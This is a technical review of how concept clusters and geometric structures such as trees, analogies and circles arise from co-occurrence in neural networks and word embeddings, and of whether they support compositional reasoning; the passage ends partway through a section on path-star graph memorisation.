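# Concept clusters and knowledge graphs inside neural networks: how they form from co-activity and whether they support compositional reasoning

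## What co-activity, concept graphs and compositionality mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of internal connections until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Although nobody gives the network a list of concepts, researchers have repeatedly found internal parts that respond to recognisable things, and parts that respond to related things tend to be active at the same time. If the parts are drawn as dots and the relations as lines, the result looks much like a map of concepts.

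The usefulness of a concept map inside a neural network depends on whether it lets the network compose concepts or only associate them. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) mentions vision models that have trouble identifying a horse standing on anything other than grass, because the horses in their training pictures were mostly at pasture. Those models had learned an association, which links two things that go together without recording how they are related or which plays which role. Composition means computing a result from parts and the way they combine, so that the same parts can be reused in another arrangement. A person who knows what a horse is and what a beach is can easily recognize a horse on a beach.

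### Units, activation vectors and features

The smallest working part of a network is a unit. It receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection (its weight), adds them up, and passes on a number that depends on the total. An activation vector is a list of numbers giving the activity of every unit in a layer at one moment. A language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a fragment of a word).

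A network can represent something with a single unit or with a pattern across many units. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, illustrates the difference with NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input had seven letter positions, each with its own pool of units, one per letter, so each active unit represented one letter in one position. Its output represented each sound as a pattern. For the vowel in "we", the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" were on and those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" were off. Each of these units also took part in many other sounds. Smolensky calls the input scheme local and the output scheme distributed.

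NETtalk's designers chose what its output units meant, but nobody chooses what the units in a language model's inner layers mean. Single units there are often hard to interpret, so researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that stands for a recognisable property of the input. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy example with two units. If the direction for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the direction for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The proportion between the two units' values represents "dogs", and neither unit does so alone. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks store concepts this way, as directions that add together.

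An outside observer sees only the sums, and has to recover the directions from them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in two steps. An encoder takes an activation vector x and returns a long list of coefficients f, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds the results to get an approximation of x. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible like this:

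loss = ‖x − Dec(Enc(x))‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term counts the nonzero coefficients, and λ sets the penalty for each. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every input and still reconstruct it well. The penalty pushes it to find directions that are each useful on their own. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues used for most of their analysis has about 16,000 features for one middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, and on average 41 of them are active at once. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is active and name it.

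The autoencoder learns its own dictionary, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the network being studied computes with the same features. The method also assumes that features are single directions, that they add, and that few are active at once. It returns a dictionary even when the network violates these assumptions, and both limits apply to every result that relies on it.

### Counting what fires together

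Co-occurrence means that two words, entities or properties appear together in the text, while co-activation means that two units or features in a network are active on the same input or stretch of text. Co-occurrence often causes co-activation, but each can happen without the other. A trained model may activate a "hospital" feature on a page that mentions only nurses and wards. An untrained model has no hospital feature to activate, however often "nurse" and "hospital" appear together in the corpus. The field uses these terms loosely, and Li and colleagues write of features "co-occurring" when they mean that the features are active together.

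Their counting procedure is typical. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features had a coefficient above 1 in each block. Two features are co-active if both pass that threshold anywhere in the same block. Block length matters a good deal because 256 tokens is a paragraph or two, so the count picks up shared topics, while counting within single tokens would pick up much tighter links.

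Raw counts of how often features fire together mislead when one feature is very common. Suppose that in 1,000 blocks of text, features A and B each fire in 100 blocks and fire together in 60. A third feature, which responds to commas, fires in 900 blocks, including 90 of those where A fires. By raw count, A is more closely related to the comma feature than to B. But a feature that fired in 100 blocks at random would overlap with the comma feature in about 90 of them and with B in only about 10.

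The phi coefficient corrects for this. Sort the blocks into four heaps: those where both features fire (m₁₁), those where only one or only the other does (m₁₀ and m₀₁), and those where neither does (m₀₀). Then

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁• m₀• m•₁ m•₀)

where the four terms under the root are the numbers of blocks in which the one feature fires, in which it stays silent, and the same two numbers for the other feature. For A and B the heaps hold 60, 40, 40 and 860 blocks, so φ = (51,600 − 1,600) / 90,000, or 0.56. For A and the comma they hold 90, 10, 810 and 90. The two products on top are both 8,100, and φ is 0. A value of 1 means that the features always fire together, 0 means no more often than chance, and a negative value means that they avoid each other.

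Jaccard similarity is a simpler measure that divides the number of blocks where both fire by the number where at least one does. For A and B, that is 60/140, or 0.43.

| Pair | Blocks shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| A and the comma feature | 90 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Jaccard ranks the features correctly here, though it gives the comma a small positive score that means nothing. Other measures do worse. The overlap coefficient repeats the raw count's mistake because it divides the shared blocks by the count of the rarer feature, which gives the comma 0.90 and B only 0.60. The simple matching coefficient counts blocks where neither feature fires as agreement, so two features that fire in 10 blocks each but never together score 0.98. Li and colleagues tried all of these measures, and a claim that two features are "strongly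 related" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

Once every pair of features has a score, an algorithm can sort the features into clusters, groups whose members are more strongly related to each other than to the rest. The score can be based on co-activation or on how similar the features' directions are, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point nearly the same way. Features for Monday and Tuesday might well point in similar directions but seldom fire on the same word, so whether clusters based on co-activation match those based on direction has to be measured separately.

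### When a graph of features holds knowledge

A concept graph has features as its nodes and measured relations between them as its edges. People also call it an internal knowledge graph, but a table of phi coefficients isn't enough to justify that name.

An ordinary knowledge graph, like the one behind a search engine, stores statements such as "Vienna is the capital of Austria". Each edge has a type (is the capital of) and a direction (from Vienna to Austria). An edge made from co-activation has neither. Suppose φ between a Vienna feature and an Austria feature is 0.5. The value is the same in both directions, and we can't tell from it whether Vienna is Austria's capital or just its largest city. Measuring influence instead of correlation, by checking whether boosting the Vienna feature raises the Austria feature, gives the edge a direction but not a type.

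In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn warned against reading diagrams of connectionist networks as diagrams of thoughts. The arrows in a network diagram mean only something like "sends activation to", whereas a linguist's tree can show that one phrase is the subject of another. Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that the names researchers write next to nodes don't affect how the network runs, since it would go through exactly the same states if somebody erased the names or swapped them. A graph with nodes labeled "Vienna" and "Austria" can therefore make a network look more knowledgeable than it is.

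A network could record relation types somewhere other than in the edges. If the step from the vector for Austria to the vector for Vienna is parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern, that shared step can represent "has as its capital". Li and colleagues look for such patterns. The graph alone also doesn't determine how a network stores the facts. It could use a lookup table of pairs (an associative memory) or an arrangement of codes in which closeness reflects distance in the whole graph (a geometric memory).

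### From Hebb to the binding problem

The idea that joint activity builds concepts comes from the study of brains. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, a lasting change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* describes two larger ideas he built on this. A cell assembly is a set of neurons and connecting pathways that act together, so that stimulating one pathway starts activity circulating through many others. A phase sequence is a series of such assemblies linked over time, which Hebb took to be the basis of a train of thought. The rule for single connections is better known, but Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, thinks the cell assembly may be the more important contribution. Of the two, the cell assembly is the closer precursor to a cluster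 of co-firing features.

Training a modern neural network involves calculating how a change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusting the weight to reduce it. No step strengthens a link merely because two units fired together, as Hebb's rule would, so the rule does not explain co-active clusters in a language model. Li and colleagues describe the structure of these clusters but acknowledge that they do not explain why it forms.

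Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that all such learning, Hebbian or not, shared one limit. It adjusts connections to match the statistics of experience, so it produces only association. Their case against association as a theory of thought rests on what they call systematicity. Native speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book may know only one of these sentences, because each entry in the book is separate from the rest. If sentences and thoughts have parts, systematicity needs no further explanation, because the two thoughts about John share the same parts. If each thought is instead a single node in a network, linked to others by weights, then a mind with only one of the two nodes is just as possible as a mind with both, and it is puzzling that we never meet one.

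They also required that a part of an expression mean roughly the same thing wherever it appears, and they called this the principle of compositionality. For example, "brown" contributes the same meaning to "brown cow" as to "brown house", though the idiom "kick the bucket" is an exception to the principle.

The argument is good against its target, but two of its premises need care when it is applied to language models. The first is that human and animal minds are systematic. Whether artificial networks are systematic is an open question, and if the argument is right, we should expect gaps in their abilities. Conklin cites several cases in which performance fell when familiar words appeared in new contexts or in longer sentences, though these studies date from 2018 to 2020 and concern systems several generations old. The second premise is that nodes have no inner parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn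 conceded that one could use a network to build a symbol-processing machine, but denied that a network could have structured representations in its own right.

The adding-up scheme described earlier reproduces the difficulty they had in mind. It represents "cats chase dogs" as the sum of the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs". Because addition ignores order, "dogs chase cats" gets exactly the same vector. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same thing would happen with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. The problem of tying each item to its position is called the binding problem. The position, such as subject, is a role, and the item that occupies it is a filler. A list of active features, or a cluster of features active together, identifies the fillers but not their roles.

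Separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would tell our two sentences apart, but they can't distinguish some longer ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed this with "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". A set of features that marks John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, and loving and hating as the actions fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. Features like "agent of a hating of Sally" would separate the two, but the number needed approaches the number of sentences in the language. The more serious problem for present purposes is that if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" are unrelated features, nothing learned about one carries over to the other, and the network has to learn each case separately, as with the phrase book.

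Smolensky's 1990 paper began, by his own account, as a response to this attack. He gave each role its own vector, multiplied each filler's vector by the vector for its role, and added the results. This scheme is known as the tensor product representation. It gives cats that chase and cats that flee different codes, built by the same rule from the same ingredients. Such codes are compositional representations, meaning that the code for a whole is built in a regular way from the codes for its parts.

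So vectors can carry structure, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged that it had generally been unclear whether models of this kind answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. There was reason for doubt because Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said that it was not enough to stipulate that a network is systematic; one had to name the mechanism that makes networks systematic. Smolensky showed that a designer could build the codes, but not that training would produce them. In 1990 he thought that learning procedures were not yet strong enough to try this on language.

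### Three claims and the evidence that could reach them

A person who reports that a network "contains a knowledge graph" may mean any of the following:

1. The structure exists. Features form clusters or graphs that chance would not produce.
2. The network uses it. Its outputs depend on the structure, and would change in a predictable way if the structure changed.
3. It extends. The structure works for combinations that were absent from training.

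None of these follows from the one before it.

The easiest claim to establish is that a structure exists. Researchers can prove mathematically that a simplified network trained on a certain kind of data must develop a certain arrangement, then look for that arrangement in a real model, for example by clustering features and comparing the result with shuffled labels. They also train probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property such as part of speech from the activation vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Some of the structure may also come from the text rather than from how the model works. If the corpus contains recipes, features for garlic and for oven temperatures will fire in the same blocks of text, whatever the model does with either.

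To show that a network uses a structure, researchers have to intervene by altering or removing internal activity and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. The prediction has to be specific, because damage to almost any busy part of a network makes it worse at something. A drop in performance after deleting a cluster is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if an edit that moves "cats" from subject to object makes the model answer questions as though the dogs had done the chasing. Even so, a network can use a structure purely for association, as the vision models presumably did with the link from horse to grass.

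Extension requires compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on combinations of familiar parts that were absent from training. Experimenters can be certain that a combination was absent if they withheld it from a small network's controlled training data, but nobody can be certain of this for a language model trained on much of the internet. A combination can also be new to a researcher's description of a model without being new to the model. McCoy and colleagues fitted their description of models' internal codes on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the description then worked for sentences in which it was. This is good evidence that the codes are regular. But the language models had surely been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject, so we can infer little from the result about how they would handle a truly new combination.

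Behavioural tests assess compositionality from a model's answers alone, often using two-hop questions, which require joining two facts through a middle item that the question does not name. An example is "What is the capital of the country where the Danube rises?" The Danube rises in Germany, so the answer is Berlin, and Germany is the bridge entity. A system relying only on association would tend to answer Vienna or Budapest, which the river passes through. A correct answer is therefore some evidence of composition, unless the Danube and Berlin appeared together in the model's training data. The test cannot show how the model reached its answer, so a model might pass without using a concept graph, or fail despite having a well-organised one.

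## How co-occurrence in data produces clusters and hierarchies: the theory

The first steps of gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, come close to Hebb's rule. Researchers have used simplified networks to work out how patterns of co-occurrence in the data then turn into clusters and hierarchies.

### How error correction starts out

Take a network with a single layer of weights, and consider the weight from an input unit for "canary" to an output unit for "can fly". Let x be the activity of the input unit, y the correct value of the output, and ŷ the value that the network computes. After each example, gradient descent changes the weight by

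Δw = λ(y − ŷ)x

where λ is a small number, the learning rate. The change is the error times the input activity. If all the weights start near zero, ŷ is near zero too, so the error is almost equal to y and the change is almost λyx. This is a product of two activities, which is the usual mathematical form of Hebb's rule. Over many examples, the changes add up to a count of how often canaries and flying went together.

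Hebb's rule and error correction soon give different results. With λ = 0.1 and both activities equal to 1, Hebb's rule adds 0.1 to the weight for each canary, so the weight reaches 5 after 50 canaries and keeps growing. Error correction adds 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081, and the weight levels off at 1. The error depends on all the active inputs at once, so if a "feathers" unit already produces the right answer, a "beak" unit that always fires alongside it gains no weight. Error correction also takes y from the training data, whereas Hebb's rule uses the receiving cell's own activity.

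Most networks also have hidden layers between input and output. The error reaches a hidden layer's weights only through the weights above it, so the hidden layer hardly changes while the weights above it are near zero. This slow start is why such networks learn some distinctions long before others.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations of learning for a linear network with one hidden layer. Each unit in a linear network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so adding a hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. Any difference the layer makes must come from how the network learns. The solution assumes small random starting weights, a small learning rate and roughly uncorrelated inputs.

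The network receives an item and has to output its properties. Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four can grow, both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The network learns from a table of which item has which property. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into modes. Each mode links a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties, and its strength s measures how much of the table it accounts for. For example, one mode has positive values for the canary and salmon and negative values for the oak and rose, and it links this pattern to a positive value for moving and a negative value for roots.

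Let a be the amount of a mode's strength that the network has learned so far. With a hidden layer,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Progress is proportional to a itself because the weights in one layer multiply the changes in the other. Learning is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s, which gives an S-shaped curve. If a starts at a tiny value ε, it comes within ε of its final value after a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). So a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

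Without a hidden layer the equation is τ da/dt = s − a. Learning starts at full speed, with the Hebb-like counting described above, and then tapers off. The time needed is about τ ln(s/ε), which barely depends on the mode's strength. For the four items, with ε = 0.01 and times in units of τ, the formulas give:

| Mode | Strength | Time with a hidden layer | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
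| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With a hidden layer, the network separates animals from plants well before it distinguishes a canary from a salmon. At first, all four items produce nearly the same pattern of hidden-layer activity. Then two clusters form, and later each cluster divides. Because related items produce overlapping patterns, hidden units that respond to one tend to respond to the other. This is the simplest account we have of how co-occurrence in data becomes co-activation in a network.

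A network learns broad distinctions before finer ones only if the broad ones are stronger. Saxe and colleagues generated data by passing properties down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations, and showed that broader branches have stronger modes in such data. They also constructed data in which clusters at a lower level are so unlike each other that the finer distinction is stronger, and the network learns it first.

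A category must also stand out enough for the network to learn it at all. In one simulation there were 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and the table looked like pure noise, but the network found the three categories hidden in it. Suppose that a category has Kₒ items and K_f properties, that its items have its properties with probability p, and that the probability elsewhere is q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

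C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

where Nₒ and N_f are the total numbers of items and properties. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26 and gets learned, while one of 35 and 35 has 0.97 and doesn't.

The theory also predicts specific mistakes during learning. In our table, the first two modes each add 0.25 to the network's score for "a salmon can fly", and the third (canary–salmon) mode subtracts 0.5. A network that has learned the first two modes but not the third therefore gives the salmon a score of 0.5 for flying, although no training example linked the two. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer never makes such errors while learning.

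Links of this kind can also help the network generalise. Suppose the network learns that canaries have some new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. It will then extend the property to other items according to how much their hidden patterns overlap with the canary's. In the example, the fully trained network gives the salmon a score of 0.37 and the oak 0.14. Before it had learned to tell the canary from the salmon, it would have given the salmon the full 1.0. This generalisation to unseen pairs is modest and works entirely by resemblance. Saxe and colleagues list binding items to roles in events among the abilities their linear model can't explain.

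### Word vectors from a table of counts

In this setup, somebody has to supply the properties, so the theory doesn't apply to methods that learn from raw text, as Nava and Wyart (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They work instead with word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector, called its embedding, based on the words that appear near it.

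Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i in a corpus and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window of text. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* has an entry for every pair of words:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Like the phi coefficient, it corrects for how common the words are. It is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as that. It always lies between −2 and 2. Near zero it is almost the same as pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), which linguists have long used to measure association between words.

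Earlier work had shown that word2vec in effect finds the main eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of scores over the words that keeps its shape when we replace each word's score by the sum of all the scores, weighted by their similarity to that word. The pattern only grows or shrinks, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Take four words, and suppose that each has similarity 1 with itself, 0.6 with its partner and 0.2 with the words in the other pair:

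| | owl | robin | daisy | poppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| robin | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| daisy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| poppy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Give the birds a score of 1 and the flowers −1. The weighted sum for "owl" is 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, and it is 1.2 for "robin" and −1.2 for each flower. So the pattern keeps its shape, and its eigenvalue is 1.2. There are four such patterns in all:

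| Eigenvalue | owl | robin | daisy | poppy | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | birds from flowers |
| 0.4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | owl from robin |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | daisy from poppy |

We get the word vectors by scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. "Owl" becomes (0.71, 0.55, 0.45, 0) and "robin" becomes (0.71, 0.55, −0.45, 0). Multiplying these vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2, which is the 0.6 we started with. Real embeddings have far fewer coordinates than there are words, so they keep only the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If we keep two, "owl" and "robin" get identical vectors, and the embedding only separates birds from flowers.

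These are the same kinds of mode as in Saxe and colleagues' network, where a mode's strength determines when the network learns it. Here, a mode's eigenvalue determines whether compression preserves it.

### From four words to WordNet

Nava and Wyart extended the example to trees of any depth. Their tree comes from WordNet, an English database that records which concepts are kinds of others, for example that owls are birds and birds are animals. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them on this tree. Their main assumption is that M* is positive, depends only on this distance, and falls as the distance grows. Real text matches this rather well on average. The fitted curve is M* = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the distance, so each extra step cuts M* by about 71 per cent.

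They proved two theorems for trees in which every branching point has two branches and all the branches are equally deep. According to the first, the eigenvectors can be chosen to be of two types. Some give the same score to all words at the same level of the tree. Each of the others belongs to a single branching point, with opposite scores on its two branches and zero everywhere else. The proof uses symmetry. A word outside these branches is equally far from matching words in each, so their opposite scores cancel.

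The second theorem ranks the patterns by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern in which every word has a positive score, so it separates no branches. Each branching point has a leading pattern that cleanly separates its two sides. Its eigenvalue is at least as large for a taller subtree as for a shorter one, so the broadest split comes first among these. For a seven-word tree (organism; plant and animal; flower, tree, bird and fish), the fitted curve gives eigenvalues of about 3.5 for the all-positive pattern, 2.7 for plants against animals, and 1.8 each for flower against tree and bird against fish.

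The test of the theorems used 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word such as "organism" or "cognition", and excluded ambiguous words. For each tree, it compared the top k eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with the top k found in real vectors. Perfect overlap would score 1, and an unrelated set of eigenvectors would score about k/15. The real vectors scored well above versions with shuffled words, both for the two roots examined closely and across the other eligible roots.

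Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors in this test directly from M*, without running the word2vec training program. The word2vec result therefore shows that real word counts are close enough to the ideal tree, but it is little evidence about how models learn. They also tested Gemma 2B, a small Google language model that learned to predict text and was never given M*. Its unembedding vectors, which it uses to score each possible next word, showed the same order of splits. This is better evidence that the pattern carries over to language models, though Nava and Wyart acknowledge that nobody has yet extended the theory to how such models learn.

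### Analogies from separate attributes

Many relations between words don't form a tree. "King" and "queen" differ in the same way as "man" and "woman", and in word2vec the vector king − man + woman is close to the vector for "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived this from the assumption that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute independently affects which other words appear near it.

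Suppose that the two attributes are royalty and gender. Words that match on royalty appear together 1.8 times as often as chance, and words that don't match only 0.2 times as often. For gender the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. Independence means that the factors multiply, so "king" and "queen" appear together 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 times as often as chance, and "king" and "woman" only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times as often. A logarithm turns products into sums, so the PMI of two words is a royalty term plus a gender term. Leaving out a constant that all the words share, each word then gets one coordinate per attribute:

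| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | −0.45 |
| queen | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| man | −1.05 | −0.45 |
| woman | −1.05 | 0.45 |

King − man + woman equals (1.05, 0.45), exactly the vector for "queen". With d attributes, the PMI table needs at most d + 1 eigenvectors, and every analogy of this kind holds exactly. Without the logarithm, the table also has weaker eigenvectors that represent products of attributes, such as being both royal and female, and these distort the parallelograms as more coordinates are used. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, vectors built from Wikipedia counts did better with the logarithm than without, as the theory predicts.

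Earlier researchers found that analogies still worked even after they removed the direct co-occurrences of all the pairs in a relation, such as king with queen and man with woman. Korchinski and colleagues repeated this with their Wikipedia counts, and accuracy hardly fell. In the model, eight attributes give 256 possible words, and deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes just 256 of the table's 65,536 entries. The other entries still show which words occur more often with male words and which with female words, so the analogies survive. Korchinski and colleagues also randomly removed 85 per cent of the words from a larger simulated vocabulary and added noise, and the analogies still held.

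### Circles and maps from continuous attributes

Some attributes vary by degrees, such as the time of year or a place's latitude. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two words are on such a scale. In Wikipedia, for example, how often the names of two months appear together depends mainly on the number of months between them.

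The eigenvectors are then waves. If x is a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1, its coordinates are

a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

The first pair of coordinates arranges the months in a circle. Later pairs go round two, three or more times a year with shrinking amplitudes a₂, a₃, …, so they add only ripples to the circle. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. For American states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map and together preserve the rough layout of the country. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors and in the internal activity of large language models. They also proved that a linear probe can read positions such as the year from a modest number of these coordinates. A successful probe for dates or latitudes may therefore reflect only pairwise word counts.

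Here too, the geometry remains when the direct evidence is removed. Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia, deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, and built vectors with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The information came from other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" wasn't.

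Compression is essential here because, with as many coordinates as words, the vectors would reproduce the table, including the deleted entries, and the circle would be lost. A smaller set of coordinates can capture only patterns that many words share. The season is one of these patterns, and the deleted entries make up a tiny part of it. Two words can therefore end up close together without ever having appeared together, because they co-occur with similar words. Similar wave-like patterns appear in networks that memorise a graph one link at a time.

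### Does orderly geometry show a mechanism?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derive the geometry of concept hierarchies from what a concept's direction should do. Moving a model's activity along that direction should make words that express the concept more likely without affecting unrelated concepts. For example, steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the model mentions an animal at all. From such definitions, they proved that the vector from "animal" to "bird" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal". They then estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3, and the results fitted the prediction.

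Nava and Wyart ran the same check on vectors they computed from their fitted curve, without a language model, and also found nearly right angles. They conclude that the angles needn't reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more damaging objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Using Park and colleagues' own code, they found the same right angles between joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, in categories filled with random objects, and in a model whose unembedding vectors were random and untrained. They attribute this partly to whitening, a transformation that Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. It evens out the spread of the vectors in all directions, which pushes them towards right angles. They also point out that random vectors in a space with as many dimensions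 as Gemma's (2,048) are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

Simple arithmetic supports them. If we invent a category containing three perpendicular vectors of length 1 and use their average as the category's vector, the dot product of that average with any member is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The step from the category's vector to a member is therefore exactly perpendicular to the category's vector. For a fourth perpendicular vector outside the category, the cosine between the corresponding step and the category's vector is −0.5. Comparing the result with wrongly matched categories therefore doesn't help much, because a meaningless category would pass that test too.

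This objection applies less to Nava and Wyart's own test. Random vectors would split animals from plants before splitting birds from fish only by chance, and Nava and Wyart got similar results for Gemma without whitening. So the order of the splits is a real property of the model, though the right angles may not be.

But even a real pattern of this kind can't show that a model composes. The matrix M* doesn't record who does what to whom, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contribute the same counts. Word vectors built from it contain the trees, parallelograms, circles and maps, but no procedure for combining words. Pairwise counts are therefore enough to explain these shapes if we find them in a language model.

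The parallelograms are the hardest case because the vector for "queen" is the sum of a royal part and a female part, and both parts recur in the vectors for other words. That makes it a compositional representation by the definition given earlier. But the regularity comes from the corpus, where royalty and gender separately affect which words appear near a given word. A network can learn this regularity without ever combining "royal" and "female" to infer anything.

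Models can still use this geometry. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use parallelograms to complete analogies and wave-like codes to do addition. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation may be useful for function but "is not driven by it". That is true by construction for vectors built from counts. For language models, the claim goes beyond their evidence, which shows that counts are enough to produce the geometry but doesn't rule out other contributions. Karkada and colleagues also found that when a prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in the model's later layers. A table of counts can't explain this, because it gives "May" the same vector in every sentence.

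## Networks that memorise a graph one link at a time

Word co-occurrence counts are so redundant that vectors built from them keep the months in order even without the months' co-occurrences with each other. Many facts lack this redundancy. Knowing that Vienna is the capital of Austria doesn't help you work out the capital of Peru, and researchers have usually assumed that networks store such facts in a lookup table. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, using graphs in which no link can be guessed from the others. Their networks still often arranged the nodes into a map of the whole graph.

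### Two ways to store a link

Let f(u)[v] be the score that a network gives node v as the next token after node u. In an associative memory, every node has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate weight matrix W holds the links:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(u) ⊗ Φ(v)

The sum runs over all linked pairs, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which Smolensky used to tie fillers to roles. If the vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the score is 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other pair, however many steps apart the two nodes are.

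A geometric memory needs no table between the vectors. In its simplest form,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

and the vectors lie so that this score reflects how close u and v are in the whole graph, even if the two never appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also call a memory geometric if only some directions of the vectors hold this information and it takes a probe to read it.

### The path-star task

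A path-star graph has a root with many arms of equal length, which never branch or meet beyond the root. All the training examples come from one fixed graph. In link examples, the network receives a node and must output a neighbour. These examples cover every link. In path examples, it receives the leaf at the end of an arm and must output the whole path from the root to that leaf. These examples cover 75 per cent of the arms. The test uses the leaves of the remaining arms, so the network has trained on every link in those arms but never on a path along them.

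In the original version of the task, designed by Bachmann and Nagarajan, the prompt lists the links of a new graph each time, and ordinary next-token training fails even on tiny graphs. Only the first step out of the root is difficult, because every later node has just one onward neighbour. To choose the right arm by lookup, the network would have to trace the path back from the leaf before producing any output. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ran a version in which they trained and scored the network on this first step alone. A network that can trace four steps out of eight then does no better than one that guesses. Training can't reward such partial progress, so learning a chain of lookups seems almost hopeless.

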